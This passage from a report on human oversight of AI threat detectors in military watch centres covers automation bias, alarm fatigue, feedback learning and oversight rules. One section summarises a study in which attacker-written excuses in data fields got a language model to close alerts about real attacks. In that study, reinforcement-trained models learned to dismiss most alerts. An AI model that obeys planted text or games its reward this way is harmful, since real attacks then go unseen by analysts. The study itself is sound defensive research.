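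These results assume that an analyst is equally likely to reject a false alarm whatever its cause. That assumption fails when the analyst and the detector make the same errors. Suppose the analysts check alerts mainly on an AIS display. They wrongly accept 5% of false alarms with correct positions but 90% of those with false positions, because their display shows the same false position as the detector's input. On a normal day, 12 of the 200 false alarms have false positions, so the analysts accept about 20, or 10%. On a day of heavy spoofing, 100 of the 200 have false positions. The same analysts following the same procedure now accept 95, and precision falls from 29% to 8%, a drop that a test on normal days would not have predicted.

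A second analyst with the same display would accept most of those 95 alerts too. Explanations can also lead analysts to partly repeat the detector's verdict. Kim and colleagues found that when experts could not explain an anomaly, they tended to ask why the model had flagged it and risked relying too much on the answer.

### Language models that sort alerts first

A language model can read every alert before the analysts do and close those it judges harmless. Canale tested this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026), using a simulation of the computer network of a large technology company with 200 staff and about 415,000 recorded events a day. Because the attacks are artificial, the researcher knows all of them and can count how many the model dismisses as harmless.

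In the main triage test, the detection software found 39 of 73 attacks and raised about 33 false alarms a day. It passed each alert to a language model with up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the people and machines involved. If the model labelled the alert "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it.

| Triage | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost, out of 39 |
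|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Flash-lite with confidence and risk limits | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |

Both models closed about 90% of the false alarms. They also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks, so no analyst would have learned of those attacks. Under the limits, the smaller model could close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software had scored the risk below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

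That is a very good trade-off in the simulation. The test covered a day and a half, so there was little more than one extra false alarm for each attack recovered. But Canale acknowledges that the simulated network is attacked far more often than a real one. If attacks were 100 times rarer and false alarms just as common as before, there would be more than 100 extra false alarms for each attack recovered.

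At Gemini 4's rates, the watch centre would be left with about 6 real alerts and 20 false ones, and checking them would take a little over four hours instead of 35. The third row of the threshold table has almost the same numbers, so in this invented case the centre could have raised the threshold instead of using a language model. Before buying a triage model, a centre should compare it with a higher threshold on its own data.

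The models lost the attacks because they misjudged real evidence, not because they hallucinated. None of their answers cited an event that was missing from the evidence, and a repeated run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts.

Plausible excuses in the data also misled them, though commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely did. A simulated attacker could write text into fields it controlled, such as a program's name or the stated reason for a request, and try again after seeing the verdict. Within eight attempts, it got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks that the model had not already closed by itself. With the limits in place, the figure was 30%. One successful text described a program as authorised for an urgent repair. A ship's crew can do something similar by falsely reporting "not under command", the AIS status for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre.

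Canale therefore recommends deciding in advance which alerts the model may close. In the complete version of the system, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts directly to analysts. The detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of these depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulated networks it missed four attacks. The detection software contributed to the success by raising several alerts for most attacks, so closing one alert did not hide the attack. A ship that produces only one alert would not have this protection.

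### Rank, query, label, reweight

An analyst's verdict can also change which alerts the detector raises later. In feedback learning, the software ranks records by anomaly score and shows an analyst the top one. After the analyst labels it as a threat or as harmless, the software adjusts the weights used to calculate the scores and ranks the records again.

Suppose the score adds up three measurements, for unusual speed, unusual course and time without AIS, each with a weight of 1. The threshold is 1.0. The analyst finds that the top-ranked ship had engine trouble and labels it harmless. A simple update subtracts half of each of the ship's measurements from that measurement's weight, so the weights become 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. After a "threat" label, the software would add the same amounts.

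| Ship | Speed | Course | Silence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker with engine trouble | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| Survey ship that switches off AIS | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| Tanker dragging its anchor | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.20 | 0.74 |

The survey ship has moved to the top, as intended. But a single correct verdict has also stopped the tanker dragging its anchor from raising an alert, because its movements resemble those of the ship with engine trouble. Smaller steps only delay this. If the software subtracted a tenth of each value, the tanker would stop raising an alert after the third such verdict.

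Siddiqui and colleagues published a feedback method of this kind in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (2018). They applied it to detectors such as the isolation forest. There the weights belong to parts of the trees, so a verdict on one ship mainly affects ships that fall into the same parts. In tests on real computer logs with simulated attacks, feedback shortened the search for malicious activity.

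*Towards an Explainable Threat Detection Tool* (Smith-Renner, Rua and Colony, 2019) describes DAART, an unsupervised detector for forward military bases that combines video, audio, radar and other sensors. It learns what is normal around a base and shows the operator a clip of anything unusual. The operator selects "Not a threat" or names the kind of threat, such as a smoke bomb, and the software uses these answers to classify later anomalies. The developers expected many harmless alerts at first and counted on feedback to reduce them. They proposed a user study with members of the public instead of soldiers but had not run it, so the paper offers no evidence that the feedback worked.

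DAART also updates its baseline whenever new sensor data arrive. So if hostile scouts watch a new base from the first day, their visits can become part of the baseline before an operator has judged any of them.

More recently, Canale trained a small language model on 1,208 labelled alerts from simulated networks. After one round of training on correct answers, the model wrongly closed 11% of alerts about familiar types of attack and 36% of alerts about types it had never seen. A second round reduced these figures to 2% and 13%. Six attempts to improve the one-round model with reinforcement learning, which gave it points for its verdicts, all made it worse, and the resulting models wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of alerts about unfamiliar attacks.

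The points system may explain why. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm, lost 1 for closing an attack, gained half a point for passing an attack to an analyst, and got nothing for passing on a false alarm. If p is the probability that the alert is an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and passing it on earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.4. In the watch centre, where p is about 0.04 for an average alert, a model trained this way would learn to close nearly everything. Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis, which the experiments could not test directly. The trained model also stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, because every training example had contained that number, so a confidence limit of 0.9 no longer blocked any answers.

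### What the detector learns wrongly

Unlike those training labels, which were always correct, analysts' verdicts can be wrong. In the watch centre, analysts accept 28 alerts a day as threats, but 20 of these are harmless, so 71% of the "threat" labels are wrong. Only about one of the 181 alerts they dismiss is a real threat. A detector that treated both kinds of label as equally reliable would learn what a threat looks like mostly from harmless alerts. It would be safer to enter a "threat" label only after an inspection or investigation has confirmed it, though this would leave very few "threat" labels to train on.

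The rare wrong dismissals also affect the detector, which learns to classify about 27 threats a month as harmless. An adversary can also deliberately get suspicious behaviour labelled harmless. If a survey ship stops over a cable ten times and does nothing, analysts will correctly label each visit harmless, and the detector may not raise an alert on the eleventh.

Verdicts also differ between people. At the company Kim and colleagues studied, some experts preferred monthly summaries and others preferred daily details. After the experts explained an anomaly, the team adjusted the model so that similar cases no longer appeared. One expert suggested dropping one way of grouping the data entirely to save effort.

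Detection of novel threats is likely to suffer most. The simulated network included rules that had learned to suppress alerts on routine harmless activity, as security teams often do by hand. These rules caught 85% of attacks from types that existed when Canale tuned them, but only 22% of attacks from ten types added later. Suppression is probably not the only reason for the gap, since nobody had written rules for the new attacks.

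### Auditing what nobody flagged

All the labels so far come from alerts. The detector flags about 1% of the 20,000 tracks, so analysts give no verdict on the other 99%, which include the threat it missed. If the centre counted only confirmed threats, it would find that the detector had flagged all of them, because analysts checked only flagged tracks.

One remedy is to have analysts check a random sample of unflagged tracks. This gives the detector labels from ordinary traffic, but the sample will seldom contain a threat, as the earlier example of the disguised ship showed. If a random sample of n tracks contains no threats, the true share of threats among unflagged tracks is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A centre that checked 20 tracks a day for a year and found no threats could conclude only that it was missing fewer than about eight a day.

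Analysts' own errors make the audit even harder. If they wrongly judged even 1% of these harmless tracks to be threats, they would report about 73 missed threats a year, and most likely none would be real. Someone has to check each one again before it counts as a miss or goes back to the detector as a label.

A centre that concentrates its checks near cables can still estimate how many threats it misses there if it records how it chose the tracks. Suppose 300 unflagged tracks a day pass near cables and analysts check 15 of them at random, so each checked track represents 20. If they find one threat in a month, the best estimate is that the centre missed 20 near cables that month, though with only one find the true number could be anywhere from one to about 110.

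Audits can also look for tracks that the detector no longer flags because of what it learned from analysts' verdicts. The centre keeps a copy of the detector from before it learned from any verdicts, scores each day's tracks with both versions, and has analysts check a few that only the old version would have flagged. The tanker dragging its anchor would be eligible for this check, since it scores 1.20 on the old version and 0.74 on the new one.

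A second analyst should recheck a separate sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the first analyst's verdicts, preferably using a different source. Analysts dismiss 181 alerts a day, and about one of these is a real threat, so a random sample of 20 has about a one in ten chance of including it. That is roughly 100 times the chance that 20 random unflagged tracks would include a threat.

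## Why analysts accept wrong alerts and dismiss right ones

An analyst can accept a machine's output when it is wrong or reject it when it is right, and armed forces have made both mistakes. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to faults in the automatic tracking and identification of aircraft, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

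*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook what the machine did not flag. *Alarm fatigue* has the opposite effect, making people respond to new alarms more slowly or dismiss them too readily after many false ones.

An analyst at the watch centre in the earlier examples could easily develop both habits. Only about 4% of the centre's alerts are real, whereas all but one of the 19,791 tracks that raise no alert are harmless. Analysts therefore learn to distrust alerts and to trust the detector when it raises none. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds here, automation bias will mostly affect the tracks that the detector did not flag.

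### Two kinds of damage

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish threats from harmless cases (*sensitivity*, d′) from how much evidence they demand before they report a threat (the *criterion*, c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real alerts that analysts confirm, and F is the share of false alarms that they accept. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The watch centre's analysts confirm 90% of real alerts and accept 10% of false ones, which gives z values of 1.28 and −1.28, a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of 0.

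The next table compares them with two invented teams. Time pressure has made one team accept half of all false alarms. The other team can still tell threats from false alarms as well as before, but it demands more evidence before accepting an alert.

| Analysts | Real alerts confirmed, of 9 | False alarms accepted, of 200 | d′ | c | Precision after the check | Threats missed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
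| Careful | 8.1 (90%) | 20 (10%) | 2.56 | 0 | 29% | 1.9 |
| Rushed | 8.1 (90%) | 100 (50%) | 1.28 | −0.64 | 7% | 1.9 |
| Dismissive | 6.8 (75%) | 6 (3%) | 2.56 | 0.6 | 53% | 3.2 |

The rushed team passes on 108 alerts a day, of which 8 are real. Its check barely improves on the detector's 4% precision, and the commander will soon notice. The dismissive team's problem is harder to notice because its precision has nearly doubled, even though it misses more than one additional threat a day.

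### Following wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

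How often people switched after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least background switched in an estimated 20% of rounds, those in the middle in 25% and those with the most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to overconfidence, because people with a little knowledge think they understand AI but do not recognise its limits. The harder rounds, with less time and more of the aircraft hidden, raised switching by three to four percentage points. That is far less than the rise from 10% to 50% in the example of the rushed team, but the rounds differed by only a few seconds, which is mild time pressure.

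The advice was often right, so switching was not always a mistake. The participants were also poor at the task, in practice identifying an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is practically guessing loses nothing by following advice, so these results are a better measure of willingness to rely on AI than of bias.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide. After adjustment for age, sex, practice results and attitudes to AI, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% of cases and civilians in 18.2%, with margins of error that do not overlap. They describe the result as the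 first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, and they took part three years after the civilians, when AI had become more familiar. They also got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of that gap. Cadets are also students, and few will have spent a night checking alerts that nearly always turn out to be harmless.

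The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, which it classes as algorithm aversion. These figures probably overstate their distrust. The cadets' percentage covers 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets had five easier rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice, or about 519). The 516 rounds therefore seem to include some in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was no answer to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

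People do much worse when they have nothing to check the advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile.

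When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, even though the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Those who kept their answer had initially been more confident in it (66 out of 100) than those who changed it (49). If the West Point cadets' first answers were right as often as they were during practice, the cadets gave way only about 11% of the time when wrong AI advice contradicted them. The groups differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the cadets could look at the aircraft again, while the drone participants had to rely on memory. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not model real military procedure. It resembles an alert at sea when there is no radar coverage or satellite image and nobody answers the radio.

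Simply telling people that AI has reached a conclusion can also sway them. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group. None chose person C until the researchers told half of them that AI had chosen C, and then 35% of that half did. One explained, "I think that advanced artificial intelligence cannot be wrong." Professional knowledge offers only limited protection. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, lay participants answered wrongly 76% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, and tutors 66%.

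Under-reliance may be more common than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found it more often, though this varied a great deal with the setting. Judges, for example, have ignored helpful AI recommendations on bail, while doctors have changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's wrong ones.

### After many false alarms

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, in which operators respond more slowly or less often because false alarms have reduced their trust in a system.

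*False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* tested how false alarms affect civilian drivers, who received warnings to move over for an approaching emergency vehicle. Drivers whose first two warnings were true moved over sooner at the third than drivers who had received false ones, and whether a driver had received one false alarm or two made no difference. A single false alarm may therefore be enough to slow people down, but the experiment can't show what happens after the 200 a day that the watch centre's analysts get.

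Other driving experiments have had mixed results on whether more false alarms make people less responsive. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were mostly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms had a benefit, because drivers who had stopped relying on the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. Similarly, an analyst who distrusts the detector may pay more attention to tracks it did not flag.

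Evidence from daily work is scarcer, and the clearest figure comes from shops. *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft* cites a study of 4,000 theft alarms at shop exits, where staff responded to only 18%. Even when they responded, they usually didn't compare the goods with the receipt. In some shops up to 93% of alarms were false, close to the watch centre's 96%. Shop assistants have other duties and little wish to accuse a customer, so naval analysts will presumably respond more often. But analysts could easily fail to check alerts properly too, by closing them without consulting anything outside the detector.

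Security analysts complain about false alarms, as the earlier interviews show, but few researchers have measured how false alarms affect their decisions. *Cry Wolf* (2020) noted that there were few quantitative experiments on cyber analysts, and it offered other researchers a simulated alert queue for running them. False alarms probably make analysts in military watch centres slower and more dismissive, but no one has published results from these centres that would show by how much.

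### Rare targets and long watches

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without an unreliable alarm. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. The tasks ranged from finding a letter among similar letters to finding a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. When targets were rare, participants' criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. They behaved like the dismissive team in the table. (The standard deviations here measure how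 much scores vary between people, so the 1.8 does not convert directly into the table's c.) The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

These findings may carry over to watch centres. In most of the experiments, 2% to 5% of images contained a target, which is close to the share of the watch centre's alerts that are real (about 4%). Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). However, spending ten minutes on an alert and consulting several sources is quite different from glancing at a picture, so the figures probably apply best to the first minute, when the analyst decides whether to investigate the alert further.

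The shift was larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people nearly always learn that there was nothing there, and they come to expect nothing. A watch centre that promptly tells analysts how each alert turned out may therefore make them more likely to dismiss alerts, although a detector that learns from their verdicts needs this information.

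People miss rare targets partly because they search less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people examine fewer objects in each X-ray image when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A target's rarity relative to other targets also matters. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, participants monitored for two kinds of target at once, and they missed the rarer kind more often and found it more slowly. An analyst who deals with smugglers every week but has never seen sabotage may therefore overlook a saboteur.

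Attention also declines over a watch. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after British radar operators on long patrols began to miss submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and report an occasional double step. During a two-hour watch, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour.

The signal in a vigilance task, such as a pointer's double step, lasts only a moment, whereas an alert stays on the screen until someone closes it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tasks and the reading of medical scans. Declining attention is therefore a greater danger for an operator who watches a live display or listens to a hydrophone than for one who works through a queue of alerts.

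Long watches can also make people more reluctant to report anything. In *Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks*, participants' false alarm rate fell from 15% in the first of four watch periods to 7.6% in the last. Practice may explain some of this drop, but requiring stronger evidence before reporting a signal would also reduce false alarms.

### Can approval become a formality?

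Critics of human oversight argue that an approval means little when people must give it at the speed of operations. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members as targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues dispute part of this, arguing that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But if commanders accept a known error rate in advance, an officer may be following orders correctly while approving each target without checking it.

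Defenders of human validation answer that trained people catch errors if they have time, independent evidence and the authority to refuse. The Soviet warning of 1983 and the Chinese ship partly support this, since people caught both errors before anyone fired a weapon or boarded the ship. But such cases become known because someone caught the error or because people died, so they can't show how often human checks work.

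The experiments suggest that evidence matters more than time. The West Point cadets had 10 seconds or less for their first answer and still seldom followed wrong advice, because the picture contained the evidence they needed. In the drone experiment, participants had unlimited time and deferred to the advice in most cases. Time matters when analysts have to get the evidence from somewhere else. If one analyst has to clear all 209 alerts in an eight-hour shift, each alert gets about two minutes and 20 seconds, enough to look at a chart but not to wait for a port office to call back.

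Training does not fully prevent this either. In the Microsoft trial described earlier, professional security analysts who saw a false verdict with a plausible reason missed a malicious email far more often than colleagues without AI. Participants in all these experiments could also refuse the advice without having to explain themselves to a superior, unlike a junior officer who holds up an operation. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how often people defer to the AI.

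A centre cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether a human check is a formality. If a system is right 95% of the time, a careful reviewer will approve about 95% of its recommendations, and so will a careless one who approves nearly everything. The careful reviewer rejects more of the wrong recommendations, but the centre can measure this only if it knows which ones are wrong.

### What helps, and by how much

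One remedy is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the score. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which this kind of measure reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study in which three such measures failed among 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also answered first, and many still changed their answers.

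A watch centre faces two further difficulties. Analysts know that the detector flagged the tracks in their queue, so the centre would have to mix in some unflagged tracks to hide this. Analysts may also have already picked up the detector's biases. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it was taken away. Recording a first judgement is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and shows how often the score changes an analyst's mind, and whether the change is for the better.

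*Adjust for Trust* found that a forced 10-second pause after the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy when the user's trust was above 8 out of 10. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not lead users with low trust to follow good advice more often.

*Test alerts* are fake threats that supervisors insert into the queue. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. With 50 test images among 150 real ones, the students found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% without test images, and did not report more false targets. In an earlier experiment with the same two letters, students whose test images always contained the same one got no better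 at finding the other. Test alerts that always show dragged anchors would therefore probably not help analysts notice divers.

Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening* found that catch trials had no advantage over having two people read each scan. Test alerts also take time to check. If the watch centre inserted one for every three real alerts, as in Becker and colleagues' experiment, it would add about 70 a day, or nearly 12 hours of checking. Using far fewer would improve detection less, but would still show how many threats analysts dismiss. Inserted false alarms would show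 how many false alarms they accept.

Displaying uncertainty has a more modest record. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on housing estimates in which showing a model's confidence helped people trust it more appropriately. The West Point cadets also responded to such information, and switched nearly twice as often when their adviser had supposedly been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, but right and wrong advice came at random under both labels, so the label was unrelated to accuracy and cadets who relied on it gained nothing. A displayed confidence is useful only if someone has compared it with results. Even an accurate display, such as "4 of the last 100 alerts like this were real", might lead analysts to miss more threats, because reminding people how rare threats are can have that effect.

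Training seems to help more against wrong advice than against missed rare targets. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, and the most AI-literate participants in the nine-country survey switched less than those with moderate literacy. Yet the radiologists and security officers in Caruso and colleagues' analysis became about as reluctant to report rare targets as novices did. Rewards may help more than training with rare targets, since a higher reward for finding them reduced the problem in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. Some researchers also made participants more willing to report targets by falsely telling them they had missed some. A watch centre could hardly do this without misleading its staff and giving the detector false labels.

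Rotating operators counters declining attention. When Mackworth's participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance held up. Staffing a live display this way takes roughly twice as many operators. People who check queued alerts may need fewer breaks, because they can move between charts, images and phone calls.

A workload limit can reduce the number of threats found if the number of alerts stays the same. Suppose the watch centre has four analysts on eight-hour shifts. If they check all 209 alerts, at about nine minutes each, and become as dismissive as the team in the table, they confirm 6.8 of the nine real alerts. If the centre limits each analyst to six hours of checking at ten minutes per alert, they stay careful but reach only 144 alerts. If those are chosen at random, about 6.2 are real and the analysts confirm 5.6 of them, fewer than the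 tired team does. The limit helps only if the centre sorts the queue well enough that the 144 alerts include at least eight of the nine real ones.

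## What military rules require and what testing can show

The rules analysts work under partly determine whether they have the time and evidence for a proper check. The best-known American rule on human judgement and autonomy covers weapons and does not apply to most software that only raises alerts.

### Which rules cover an alert

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover a detector that monitors ship tracks near a cable and alerts an analyst, or software like PRODIGAL that looks for insider threats on a computer network.

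The boundary is less clear when an alert can lead to an attack. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators". A detector connected to a ship's gun is plausibly part of the weapon. If the detector instead sends the alert to a headquarters, which radios it to the ship, the detector probably isn't part of the weapon, although the gunner may know no more about the evidence than in the first case.

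*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes only tightening the existing terms, which people often confuse. The CSIS proposal would bring targeting platforms such as Maven under the directive's testing rules, but probably not the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, because it answered a question about goods and did not select a target.

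The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The 2023 text had not yet been updated in July, so anyone relying on it may need to check for a newer version. The memorandum also ordered a policy on AI in national security systems by the same date, which could matter more for detectors because it is not confined to weapons.

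The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued in January (Department of War, 2026), covers intelligence, and one of its priority projects is to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. But it contains no procedure for checking what the models produce. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also calls for the newest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. Usage and "mission impact" will largely determine which systems keep their funding. A chatbot that analysts use constantly could do well on these measures despite frequent errors, unless those errors count against its mission impact.

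Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, so it should cover Nordic Warden. It makes senior officers responsible for AI and requires an assessment of each system's risks. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, also apply beyond weapons. They call for AI that is lawful, accountable, explainable and traceable, reliable and governable, and for steps to reduce bias. Neither document specifies which sources an analyst should consult before a warning goes out.

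The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A navy that also used its detector to catch illegal fishing would lose the exclusion for that use. Even then, Article 14, on human oversight, would apply only if the Act classed that use as high-risk.

| Rule | Does it cover software that only raises alerts? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
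| Directive 3000.09 (US, 2023) | Only as part of a weapon system | Human judgement over the use of force, trained operators, realistic tests |
| Pentagon AI strategy (US, 2026) | Yes | Rapid adoption, with no set check on outputs |
| JSP 936 (UK, 2024) | Yes | Responsible senior officers and risk assessments |
| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | Accountability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off |
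| EU AI Act (2024) | Not if the use is exclusively military | For high-risk systems, overseers who understand the system's limits |

### Judgement without a procedure

US officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operational decisions, according to Ynetnews. The officials are anonymous, but the published documents are consistent with their account. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes another source as saying there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

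Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September, two days before CNN published its story, gave a similar warning. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they said human approval might not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions. The three senators who wrote after the CNN story asked inspectors general to investigate. An investigation could establish what went wrong but would not by itself create a standard.

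An analyst who glances at a score and clicks "approve" has arguably exercised human judgement. To prevent this, a rule must describe the check in enough detail for an inspector to tell whether it took place. The right-hand column below gives invented examples for a watch centre.

| Part of the check | General requirement | Requirement an inspector could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Exercise appropriate judgement | Compare the ship's position with a source other than AIS, or record that none was available |
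| Time | Allow meaningful review | Give each alert ten minutes, and report how many alerts got less |
| Qualifications | Use trained staff | Use analysts who have passed a test on past alerts within the last year |
| Records | Keep the process traceable | Save the score, the model version, the sources opened and the verdict |
| Labels | Be transparent | Mark every claim that came from a model and that nobody has checked |

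Some existing rules are this detailed. Article 14 of the EU Act requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Most of the article is more general. For example, it requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which an inspector would struggle to confirm.

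A Pentagon instruction in effect since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical for security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used. Checks on intelligence reports should arguably be at least as specific, since a false report can send armed personnel to board a ship.

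A detailed procedure has disadvantages too. Analysts may tick off the listed steps without thinking, and an adversary who learns that the second source is always coastal radar can operate outside its coverage. The procedure should therefore set minimum checks and leave analysts free to do more.

### Labels on AI-assisted reports

The United States had a limited labelling rule until June 2026. The Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security prohibited intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless a warning made this clear to the reader. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind that framework and its guidance. The false report about the Chinese ship circulated in the spring, when the framework was still formally in force. But the analyst had supplied the intelligence and asked the questions, so the report was arguably not based solely on AI output.

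A rule that covers every AI-assisted report would close this gap, but if most analysts use a chatbot for spelling or formatting, most reports will carry the label and readers will learn to ignore it. A label on individual claims is more useful. For the ship, it might have read, "A chatbot identified this cargo from the manifest. No specialist has confirmed it."

The label also has to stay with the claim when it is copied. If a second report repeats the cargo claim without the label, readers may mistake it for an analyst's own finding and count it as confirmation of the first report. Software can help by attaching the label to the claim in the database, as long as staff don't retype the claim.

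### Testing the detector and the analyst together

In acceptance testing, a buyer finds out whether a whole system is good enough for service, and in a watch centre that system includes the analysts. The detector in the earlier examples flags 9 of 10 threats, so it would meet a contract that required 90% detection. But the analysts dismiss about one of those nine, so the centre misses 19% of threats.

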